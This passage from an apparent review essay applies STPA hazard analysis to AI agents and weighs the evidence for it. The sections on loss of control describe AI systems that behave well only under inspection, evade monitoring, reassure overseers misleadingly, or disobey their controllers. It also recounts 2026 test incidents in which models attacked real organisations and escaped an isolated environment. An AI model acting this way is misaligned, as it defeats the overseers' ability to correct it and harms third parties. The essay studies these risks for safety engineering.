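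Nobody attacked the system, and each tool worked as intended. Tests that only simulate attacks would miss this kind of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 336 public reports of agent failures, finds the same gap when it compares its records with an attack-only test, although its authors' employer sells security products for agents.

The usual four types of unsafe control action fit a tool call well, as an illustrative table for the email tool shows.

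| Type | Agent sends an email about a changed meeting |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not email Bob when it has moved his meeting. |
| Provided | The agent emails Bob when the message contains details of the user's medical appointment. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent emails Bob the new time before the calendar has accepted the change. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because sending an email is a single command |

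Doshi and colleagues take a shorter route, without a control structure or the four types. As in the sepsis example, they derive the losses from what stakeholders value: a leak of private information for the user, and late news of a change for the other people at the meeting. They then ask what behaviour could lead to each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements:

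- REQ1: Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user has authorised it.
- REQ2: Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

A language model may follow these instructions most of the time, but nobody can verify that it always will. Doshi and colleagues therefore translate them into specifications about where data may go and in what order tools may run:

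- SPEC1: The details of an event are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- SPEC2: Directly after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

To enforce SPEC1, software attaches a label to each piece of data and tracks the data from tool to tool. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so the software blocks any email to him that contains the appointment's title. The model does not have to recognise that the appointment is sensitive.

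The rules come in four tiers, and software outside the agent would apply them to every tool call.

| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data goes into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first notification to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

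Many existing safeguards instead use a second model to screen the agent's actions. If such a filter stops 99 attacks in 100 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A rule that blocks a data flow blocks it every time. Another common safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action, but people who see too many requests start to approve them automatically, as the Therac-25's operators did. The confirmation tier is therefore only for ambiguous or high-stakes actions.

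This approach depends on labels that describe each tool and its data. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that many agents use to connect to their tools, supports only minimal, optional labelling. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels that show what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether anyone has verified its output. A label can also be set to "unsure", which triggers a request for confirmation.

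### What the guarantee covers

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the agent, its tools and its rules in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set limit. It quickly found sequences in which private data leaked when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the attendees.

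This result concerns a small logical model. When they published, Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to intercept real tool calls. They also had not measured how many risky interactions the rules would catch, how often users would have to confirm an action, or how much useful work the rules would block.

The guarantee also covers only hazards that someone has written a rule for. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could move a high-priority meeting or delete an important event, and neither specification prevents this. Wrong labels are another weakness, because the software will let medical appointments through if a supplier's tool marks them as public.

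SPEC1 may also block too much. The agent chose 3 p.m. because of the appointment, so on a strict reading the new time is derived from private information and Bob is not allowed to see it, but SPEC2 requires the agent to tell him. The user could allow the disclosure by approving the new time, but an office calendar would produce many such cases, and each would add a request for confirmation or an exception to the rule.

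### A model without a fixed use

Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for one that can do almost anything. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which discusses models of the GPT-3 generation, argues that such general systems are also hard to evaluate. It proposes specifying an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions a car is designed to handle.

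Such a domain is harder to enforce on a language model than on a car. Software can compare a car's position with a map and block automated driving on the wrong kind of road. A developer who wants to block requests for medical advice would usually need another learned component to recognise them, and that component can also make mistakes.

A developer who does not know what users will ask an agent to do still knows which tools it has, and those tools limit what it can do. An agent with no way to send messages cannot email anyone, whatever the user types. An analyst can therefore start with the tools, work out the worst that each could do, and remove or restrict the dangerous ones. This approach is much less effective for an agent that can run any code or open any website, because it can use these general tools in place of many of the tools it lacks.

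The analyst also has to include the parts around the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists the assembled prompt, memory, tools, permissions, monitors, logs and human roles. The people include someone who sets the task, someone who reviews the output and someone who can take the system offline. Two products can use the same model and differ in all of these. An analyst can build a control structure for one product, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents one for a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis.

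Developers discover many of a general model's capabilities after training, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out. By contrast, aircraft designers decide what an aircraft will do before they build it. An analyst may not learn what a tool lets an agent do until somebody has tried it.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, is more pessimistic. To build a narrow system, developers had to define its task, find suitable data and measure its behaviour, so they had to face the questions that safety depends on. A police force can now buy a general-purpose model and use it without doing any of this. The paper argues that this follows directly from the model's generality and that better design cannot fix it. The designers of the calendar agent did define a task for a general model, which suggests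 that design can help, but they chose to do so, and a police force in a hurry may not.

### Loss of control in STAMP terms

AI researchers use "loss of control" in several senses. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses it for humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Other writers reserve it for a permanent loss of human oversight. In STAMP the phrase is much broader and covers any system that violates its safety constraints, such as a train that moves with its doors open. STAMP works for trains, but it may not work for software that resists being switched off, even though AI researchers use the same phrase.

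Steve Barrett and four colleagues try to connect the two senses in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Their control structure is a single loop in which human controllers use an actuator, such as a software update or an emergency shutdown, to act on a process that contains an AI, and a sensor returns information to them. The analysis covers only systems in operation. It leaves out managers and regulators, groups of interacting agents, AI that assists the human controllers, and people who want to subvert control.

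To fill in the framework, Barrett and colleagues started from the *STPA Handbook*'s diagrams of causal factors. For each part of the loop, they asked how an advanced AI in the process could lead to a loss of control there.

| Part of the loop | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision rule | Constraints are missing, outdated or dropped too early, or the controller is too slow | A company will not shut down an AI because its revenue depends on it |
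| The controller's process model | The controller is wrong about the AI's goals, abilities or behaviour | Tests do not distinguish the goal that developers intended from the one the AI learned |
| The controlled process | The AI does not carry out a command | The AI gives its goals different priorities from the ones its designers intended |
| The actuator, the sensor and delays | Commands or feedback are missing, late or false | An update arrives after the danger has changed |

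Analysts can use the full table to prompt their thinking in step 4. Barrett and colleagues call it preliminary and incomplete. They derived it from their own reasoning about each part of the loop, not from accident records, so it does not show which factors are common.

The analysis has been tried on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario, plotters adopt new code words while an update is still waiting for approval. In another, the controllers tell the agent to flag every use of a certain term, and it does not comply because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. The controllers then force it to comply, which increases the danger.

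The sampling would provide weak feedback even if the agent were obedient. Suppose 10,000 conversations go unflagged and five of them concern a real plot. If the controllers read 100 at random, they have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. The example also lists only one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. It doesn't list the wrongful arrest of an innocent person, although one of the scenarios mentions people affected by false alarms.

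Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues studied a more specific case in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents to reconstruct a typical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. Loss of control here means that people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

One unsafe control action in the analysis is that the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This may happen because the decision procedure takes too long or a warning waits in a queue. The public sources describe monitoring with a 30-minute delay. An agent that ran one command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time, even if the monitoring worked as designed.

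Carlucci and colleagues also looked for missing controllers in the published safety policies. They found a named controller with authority to expand an AI's deployment, but none with authority to restrict it. Because the analysis relies on public documents, and a company may well have such a person without saying so, it raises questions for companies but does not establish that the hazards exist.

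### The dispute over catastrophic risk

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that safety researchers should not start from loss of control. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical inventions such as artificial general intelligence, because they think these questions draw attention away from how risk arises when components interact in real systems. They also say the community concerned with existential risk has settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignored the lessons of safety science.

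Barrett and colleagues argue that STAMP suits AI because its methods were made for systems that include people, who are also hard to inspect and can also deceive. Engineers have applied it to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of employees who together know far more than the executive does. But Barrett and colleagues accept that an AI may differ greatly from people in speed and in how widely it can deceive. They call it an open question whether their framework applies to AI far beyond human ability, and say there can be no evidence yet.

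Much of the disagreement does not apply to present-day agents. The coding agent works within a system of engineers, reviewers, permissions and deadlines, so an analysis of it studies the interactions that Kroll and colleagues want studied. Loss of control at this scale is also no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026, models from OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

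The dispute is harder to resolve for systems that nobody has built. STPA can start before a detailed design exists, so the lack of a finished product does not rule it out. But the designers of a new aircraft know roughly what its engines will do and who will fly it. For an imagined superintelligence, an analyst would have to invent the controllers, commands and feedback, and the results would largely reflect what the analyst invented. Barrett and colleagues reply that even a failed attempt could be useful, because designers who cannot find a control structure that would work have learned that they should not build the system.

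STPA cannot determine how much attention extinction risk deserves. An analyst can list human extinction as a loss alongside a wrongly refused benefit, but the method provides no way to divide a budget between them. The distraction that worries Kroll and colleagues is partly a matter of how budgets are divided.

### A process that anticipates its controller

An AI in the controlled process may contain a model of its human controller, so unlike a chemical reactor, it may behave differently when someone is watching. Barrett and colleagues describe a system that behaves as intended during tests and pursues other goals when detection is less likely.

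Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), among others, to study how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to an accident. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. STPA does not need the assumption, because an analyst can write a scenario in which feedback is false for any reason.

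Feedback that shows no problems is less informative if an agent can predict when it will be inspected. Suppose a company inspects 1,000 of an agent's 10,000 runs and finds no violation. This is strong evidence about the other 9,000 if the agent behaves the same way in every run, but no evidence if it behaves well only in the runs it predicts the company will inspect. Random inspections help only if the agent cannot tell which runs they cover.

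An analyst can adapt the method by drawing the control structure twice, as Rismani and colleagues did for the sepsis alarm. The first diagram treats the agent's reports as feedback, and the second treats them as control actions on the human, since a well-timed reassurance can stop a person from intervening. The analyst can then check the reports against the four types of unsafe control action. For example, the agent may omit a report, give a misleading one, or give it too late. Each case shows a need for information from a source the agent cannot influence, or for a constraint that does not depend on its reports, such as removing a tool.

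An incomplete list of paths to a hazard is more dangerous when the system is capable and has its own reasons to avoid control, because it might search for a path the analyst overlooked. An ordinary process would take that path only by chance.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on a simulated network. A contractor called Irregular supplied the environments, which were supposed to have no internet connection, but some did.

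Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the organisations' role. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a connection was open. The company attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither side knew about the connection. Nobody had carefully checked every route to the internet before the tests or monitored the logs in real time.

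Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records it had missed in its first search.

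Other customers of Irregular had similar incidents. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, which its model then attacked. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, Irregular told the BBC that Meta's incident came from the same problem with the test environment. Willison also reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, which Google confirmed months later.

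Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one issue in "a single evaluation scenario", which the company fixed before the first disclosure. Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The two companies may be using "scenario" differently, but nobody has explained the discrepancy. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred. The Record also distinguishes these cases from the break-in at Hugging Face, where the models escaped from a test environment instead of using a connection that people had left open.

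As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a CAST or an STPA of these incidents. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares the records of OpenAI and Anthropic, and *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes a different approach to the wider subject. The interpretation below is the author's own and relies on the companies' public statements.

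The hazard was that a model with instructions to attack could reach computers outside the exercise. Anthropic's unsafe control action was starting a test while the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular had the same wrong process model, in which the environment was isolated, and Anthropic passed this error on to its models in the prompt. The prompt could not protect against the hazard because it repeated the assumption that needed checking. An independent test of the connection would have corrected the error for Anthropic, Irregular and the models.

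The affected organisations were not part of the control structure. They had not agreed to take part, did not know that a test was running and had no obvious person to call. Anthropic told them more than three months after the tests began to go wrong. A constraint here might require the tester to detect any contact with an outside system within minutes, stop the test and inform the system's owner.

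Only Irregular worked with all four companies, so it was best placed to notice that their problems had a common source. Irregular published its report in August and says it waited for its customers to comment before publishing. The wait may have been fair to the customers, but it slowed feedback to everyone else. The dates on which Irregular privately warned each customer are not public.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated. A CAST would include both the missing connection test and the models' conduct in its explanation of the incidents.

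However, it would need facts that are not yet public, such as what the contracts required, who set up the connection, and what each company thought the other had checked. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees. A full account of the misunderstanding would also need information from the people at Irregular.

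## Does the method find hazards that other methods miss?

An STPA of the 2026 cyber tests might have led someone to check whether the environments were cut off from the internet, but a good checklist might have done the same. To find out whether STPA adds anything, researchers have to apply several methods to the same system and compare the results. In one controlled experiment, groups that used STPA produced longer and more varied lists of safety requirements than groups that used fault trees or FMEA. There is weaker evidence that STPA finds important hazards that other methods miss, especially in systems with learned components.

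### An experiment with three methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, fault trees and FMEA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, 16 master's and five bachelor's. All had some background in software for embedded systems, such as the computers inside cars, but little experience of safety analysis.

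The researchers divided the students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time.

| System | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door controller | Group C | Group B | Group A |
| Anti-lock brakes for a car | Group B | Group A | Group C |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | Group A | Group C | Group B |

Each group used all three methods, so an unusually able group could not skew the results towards one of them. Before each task, the group had two hours of training in the method it would use. The students then had up to two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of software safety requirements, such as a rule that the train doors must stay shut between stations.

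Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored each list on recall and coverage. Recall was the list's share of all the requirements that the three methods produced. Coverage was the share of requirement types that the list included, such as requirements about missing inputs, wrong outputs or missing feedback.

| Average over the three systems | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 23% | 33% | 44% |
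| Coverage | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They rated STPA as more applicable to software than FMEA but found its diagrams and tables somewhat harder to follow than those of the other two methods.

Each average comes from only three reports, so one group that scored high by luck could have produced it. But the three scores can be calculated from their average, median and standard deviation. The recall scores are roughly as follows, though it is not possible to tell which score belongs to which system.

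| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 18% | 36% | 45% |
| Another system | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| The remaining system | 30% | 30% | 40% |

STPA led on all three systems, which is better evidence than the averages alone. Its lead in coverage was less consistent. By the same calculation, the STPA reports covered 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the types, and the FMEA reports covered 50, 60 and 80 per cent.

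### Did STPA find anything that the others missed?

The recall scores show a problem with how the researchers counted. On each system, the three shares add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding. Shares of a common pool add up to 100 only if no two methods find the same requirement. For example, if two methods together find ten different requirements, and one finds five and the other six, they must have found one in common. Their shares are then 50 and 60 per cent, which add up to 110.

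Three groups analysing the same train doors are likely to find some of the same requirements. The researchers probably added up the three lists and counted a shared requirement once for each list it was on. The score would then measure the length of each list compared with the others. A group could have the longest list even if the other two had, between them, found everything on it.

The coverage scores avoid this problem, but the types of problem they cover came from a NASA guidebook on software safety and from Leveson's own classification of control flaws in *Engineering a Safer World*. A student using STPA looks for missing feedback because the method requires it, then gets credit for finding a type of problem from Leveson's classification. Missing feedback can cause accidents, so the credit is reasonable, but scores based on a classification of component failures might have ranked the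 methods differently.

Counting requirements put fault trees at a further disadvantage, because it favors a wide search and each fault tree covers only one known hazard. If the students had needed to find every combination of faults that could open a train's doors between stations, the fault tree might have done best.

Time explains part of STPA's lead. The STPA groups took 23 per cent longer than the FMEA groups and listed about 36 per cent more. If the FMEA groups had continued at the same pace for another 22 minutes, they would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. They had time to do so, but stopped early. The averages again imply that the slowest FMEA group stopped after about 99 of the 120 minutes allowed, while one STPA group seems to have used the full time. Perhaps the four types of unsafe control action kept prompting the STPA students to ask new questions after the FMEA groups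 felt that their tables were complete.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the difference in effectiveness between each pair of methods was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large. Their test used only nine reports. The usual form of the test also assumes that the recall scores are independent, but a larger share for one method leaves less for the other two.

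The researchers acknowledge that students may not be representative of professionals. An engineer with 20 years of experience in FMEA knows many failures that no beginner would think of, and might find them with any method. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence of what beginners produce in two hours. That is still useful, because many people who might analyse an AI system would be beginners.

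### A comparison by STPA's developers

Leveson and colleagues addressed the question more directly in a 2014 case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended practice for assessing aircraft safety that combines several techniques, including fault trees and FMEA. They found that STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 omitted, particularly those connected with software, human factors and operations.

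A result like this would justify learning a new method, but STPA's developers made the comparison themselves, so they knew the method better than anyone and had a reason to want it to do well. Two of their criteria were the roles of people and software in the analysis, both areas where STPA is meant to be strong.

The comparison may also reflect what each analysis was supposed to cover. If one team includes the pilots in its diagram and the other leaves them to a separate department, only the first will find hazards in what the pilots do. One can fairly defend STPA as a way of setting the scope because it makes analysts include the pilots, but that does not show it would find more than the older techniques if both teams had to cover the same things.

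### The Google pilot

In 2021, Falzone and Thomas reported on a pilot at Google that applied STPA to the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Falzone and Thomas claimed that the analysis would likely have prevented at least four major incidents.

The claim is encouraging because it concerns real incidents at a large company, and the work of two part-time engineers is little effort for avoiding four of them. But it is a claim about what would have happened, and such claims are weak for several reasons.

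Hindsight can make a general scenario look like a prediction of a specific failure. An engineer who knows that a service failed because of a wrong configuration can easily recognise that failure in a scenario such as "the controller acts on outdated information". Before the incident, the same scenario could have described hundreds of possible failures, and nobody would have known which one to look for.

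Finding a problem does not prevent it. Somebody has to choose it from a long list, pay for a change and make sure that the change works. Suppose an analysis produces 300 scenarios, four of which would turn into major incidents if nobody acted, and the company has time to deal with 30. If it chose at random, it would prevent an average of 0.4 incidents. Experienced engineers would choose much better, but they would still pass over some scenarios that looked unlikely at the time.

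A retrospective claim also needs a comparison. The same two engineers might have found some of the four problems if they had spent five months reading old incident reports or reviewing the design in the usual way. In a stronger test, two teams would use different methods to list scenarios, then seal their lists. After a year, people who did not know which method had produced which list could match new incidents against both. This would prevent hindsight from influencing the lists, though it would not show whether the company would have acted on the warnings.

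### Do different analysts find the same hazards?

If two competent teams apply STPA to the same system and produce very different lists, the lists depend more on the team than on the method. The Stuttgart experiment cannot show whether this happens, because each of its three STPA groups analysed a different system.

Different analysts are likely to get different results. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge in their PHASE guideline that analysts' values and perspectives affect the result, and that analysts can choose to leave out social factors. They call for industry standards on what a good analysis should look like. In the sepsis example, a small change in the wording of the hazards brought a late pharmacy delivery into the analysis.

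The amount of overlap between two independent lists is useful for more than checking the method's consistency, because it gives an idea of how much both analysts missed. Suppose that Anna and Ben each find 20 hazards and have 10 in common. Together they have found 30. Ben found half of Anna's hazards, so if he was equally likely to find any hazard, he found about half of all there are. The total would then be about 40, and about 10 would still be missing. The general formula, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of hazards on both, is:

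estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) / m

The estimate is too low if the analysts think alike. If Anna and Ben trained together and have 16 hazards in common, the formula gives a total of 25, only one more than the 24 they have found between them. Yet both may have overlooked every hazard that someone with a different background would have noticed. High agreement is therefore reassuring only when the analysts differ, which is a reason to choose them for their different backgrounds, as the guideline advises.

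### What practitioners thought of the methods

Some of the evidence from machine learning is about whether people find the methods promising. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The interviewees worked at six companies, in jobs that involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviews took place between June and August 2022 and mostly lasted about an hour.

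The interviewees said that in their existing work they usually began by mapping possible harms, using published research, free brainstorming, structured questions or imagined best and worst cases. Engineers also tested models for accuracy and for differences between groups of people, and tried to provoke bad outputs. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but the methods varied by project, and several interviewees wanted clearer guidance.

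The interviewer then introduced FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using the example of a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes and was followed by ten minutes of discussion. The interviewer alternated which method came first so that neither always had a fresh audience.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What interviewees liked | Its ordered steps; its similarity to exercises that some of them already used | It starts with stakeholders and losses; it relates a model to people and to other systems |
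| What worried them | It has no systematic way to consider how people interact with the model | It may reduce complex social relations to arrows; it needs more training and more coordination between teams |

They thought both methods would add structure to their work, but were less sure how to apply either one to a model with no defined use, such as a large language model. Some also found it hard to see how to draw a control structure for the inside of a model, or where to draw the boundary for a harm such as environmental damage.

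Many of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed expected company culture to hinder the use of STPA, because product teams get credit for launches and an assessment can delay them. The interviewees were interested in exploring STPA only if they could see concrete evidence of how it worked and what it delivered. The interviews could not provide this evidence, because nobody counted hazards or completed an analysis. The interviewees talked through how they would apply the steps to a system they knew, but ran out of time before they could give adequate feedback on loss scenarios.

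The sample probably leaned towards people who would welcome such methods. The researchers found their first interviewees through networks, publications and conference talks, then asked them to recommend others. Everyone interviewed already worked on social and ethical risk, and only two were engineers. A product team under pressure to launch might have been less enthusiastic.

The researchers conclude that frameworks of this kind are "necessary but not enough". Their interviews support "not enough" better than "necessary", because practitioners wanted more structure, which a better checklist or a stricter ethics review could also have provided. Martelaro and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion in an earlier, smaller study. After interviewing eight people, they concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems, though they too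 thought that practitioners needed a framework.

### Both methods on text-to-image models

A year later, in *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. According to a later guideline by Rismani and colleagues, STPA offered a more structured way to identify sources of harm and took account of hazards in the context, such as how a company organises its development work and builds a model into a product.

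In the published STPA, the analysts found 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of the training data, 16 in combining the image model with its filters, and nine in an artist's use of the finished product. Many of the 47 concern communication between people. For example, the ethics team may have such a backlog of reviews that it sends its data-filtering requirements too late, and the product team goes ahead with old filters. In another scenario, a client gives a filmmaker such vague instructions that the storyboard misrepresents what the client wanted.

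An FMEA that lists only the parts of the model would miss these problems. But an analyst can also apply FMEA to the steps of a process, and some of the interviewees in 2022 suggested this for dataset development, annotation, training and evaluation.

| Analysis | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| FMEA of the filter | The filter removes harmless captions, so the training data lose variety. |
| FMEA of the development process | The ethics team sets the filter requirements late, so the product team uses old ones. |
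| STPA of the development process | The ethics team sets the filter requirements too late, when the product team has already filtered the data. |

The last two entries are nearly the same. For this hazard, looking at the development process matters more than which method the analyst used. A fair comparison would therefore give both methods the same boundary and information.

STPA might still be better at finding missing information flows, such as the missing reports from the classifier that screens the storyboarding product's images. An analyst who draws a control structure can see that an arrow is missing, whereas a list of the existing process's steps has no obvious row for a report that isn't part of the process. A careful analyst working from the list could still ask what information each step needs.

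FMEA has the advantage of including a way to set priorities. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, expected frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. A team can then deal with a failure that scores 120 (8 × 3 × 5) before one that scores 40. These scores may be little better than guesses for a new AI system. One interviewee said that people often cannot tell whether a future risk is 10 or 90 per cent likely.

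### The trial with students

Rismani and colleagues tested the first version of the PHASE guideline by teaching it in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems. They also introduced it at workshops and tutorials, including one at Stanford and one at a 2024 conference on fairness and accountability. Four people commented on an early draft. The researchers used the feedback to make the guideline clearer.

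Trying the guideline on students was a sensible way to improve it, because it is for people with no training in system safety and students can show where such people get stuck. Rismani and colleagues also write that the trial helped them to "validate" the guideline. That is a stronger claim, because following the steps correctly is different from finding the right hazards. To test whether the guideline helps people find the right hazards, one could give it to half the class, give the other half an ordinary list of possible harms, and ask both to analyse a system whose problems the teacher knows but the students do not.

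Such a test would still be biased toward the teacher's view of which problems matter. It would also end once the hazards were listed, as the guideline's own assignment did. The students did not have to write safety requirements, so the assignment could not show whether their analyses would have led anyone to change a design.

### A longer list and a safer system

Many of the favourable results come from people assessing their own methods. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aircraft industry's practice, Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA favourably, and Rismani and colleagues evaluated PHASE. This is normal for a new method, since its inventors are often the only people who know how to use it. But even honest inventors will choose examples that suit their method, work harder on the analysis they believe in, and recognise its findings more readily, which can make the results too favourable.

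Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not invent STPA, but their research group had some connection with it. One of the three people who piloted the experiment was developing software to support STPA, and all three knew the method well. The researchers took precautions missing from the other comparisons by assigning students at random and not telling them the hypotheses.

Even a neutral comparison of hazard lists would not show which method better prevents serious harm. Suppose one method produces 40 hazards, of which three could kill someone, and another produces 20, of which four could. The second may save more lives despite its shorter list. The team using the first method also has to read through 37 less serious entries to find the three deadly ones, and may run out of time or patience. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's recall score gives every requirement the same weight, so it does not account for such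 differences in severity.

A fault tree may not be the right method to compare with STPA at an AI company. According to the interviews, companies already rely on brainstorming, structured questions and tests that try to make a model misbehave, so STPA has to add enough to these methods to justify the extra work. It is especially hard to compare STPA with tests by counting the hazards each finds, because a harmful output in a test shows that the failure is possible, while a loss scenario may describe something the model would never do. But STPA can also find organizational problems that no test of the model would reveal, such as the ethics team sending its requirements late.

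The most convincing evidence would be fewer accidents, but it is difficult to collect. Serious accidents are rare, and a company that uses STPA is likely to be careful in other ways too. Rismani and colleagues write that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. They also point out that regulation and organisations changed when those industries adopted it, so it is hard to tell how much hazard analysis contributed. Much of the progress also came before STPA existed, when engineers used FMEA and fault trees.

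## What does the analysis cost, who uses it, and can language models do part of it?

An STPA mainly requires time from people who know the system, and published analyses seldom report how much. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, a talk at an MIT workshop, Thomas and Young (2026) recommend two to five days of training and then a first project with an experienced facilitator. They report that the US Air Force followed these steps in about one to two weeks to analyse an AI-flown aircraft before a flight test, compared with five months of part-time work for the Google pilot project.

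For other systems, the number of entries gives a rough estimate of the work involved. The small system in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* could have 320 loss scenarios. If four people met to discuss each one for ten minutes, they would spend about 53 hours in meetings, or 213 person-hours, before writing any requirements.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) lists five kinds of expertise that the team also needs: knowledge of the technology, knowledge of the safety standards, experience of how such systems fail in practice, understanding of the setting, and judgement about risk. Few people have all five. For example, an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is a minor danger in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of an elderly person with dementia. An engineer who knows the arm's motors may not realise that someone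 with dementia could ignore a warning.

Access to the right people can be harder to get than expertise. The Veterans Affairs analysts could interview staff, but the analysts who studied an AI company's coding agent had only public documents.

### An audit of a real project

Thomas and Young audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the results had disappointed the sponsor, who had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The auditors interviewed the people involved, read their diagrams and tables, and scored the work against J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which sets out the terms, steps and deliverables of an STPA. The standard is published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace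 engineering.

| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| – | Not applicable | 2 |

The team had used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the analysis. In an invented example, a table headed "unsafe control actions" contains the entry "the model gives a wrong answer". The entry lacks the controller, context and hazard that step 3 requires, so nobody can turn it into a useful constraint.

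Thomas and Young identify three causes. The project had no experienced facilitator to set the scope and check quality, the team had no formal training in STPA, and nobody had planned who would take part and how they would review the work. They also warn that a long spreadsheet is not enough for decision-makers, and advise teams to present the most important findings, explain the value of each, and estimate what it would cost to fix the problem later.

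The scores are harsh on the team because, as the auditors point out, the standard only came out in March 2025. One project also can't show which errors are common. Thomas helped develop STPA, and both auditors advise organisations, so they have an interest in remedies such as training and facilitators. They value the standard partly because it let them explain the poor results without concluding that STPA doesn't work. They may be right about this project, but if auditors blame poor execution every time a project disappoints, no failure can count as evidence against STPA.

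### Who uses it on AI systems?

The Air Force analysis informed a real flight test. Other public examples range from an internal office tool to designs that nobody has built.

Amazon Robotics is developing a safety framework for mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses where people work. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) lists three losses, three hazards, nine unsafe control actions and eight safety requirements. Two of its scenarios involve no broken parts. In one, the robot's vision model makes mistakes about staff in yellow vests because its training data did not match what they wear. In the other, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and each robot's perception delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, a robot would travel 36 centimetres during the longer delay, up from about 4.

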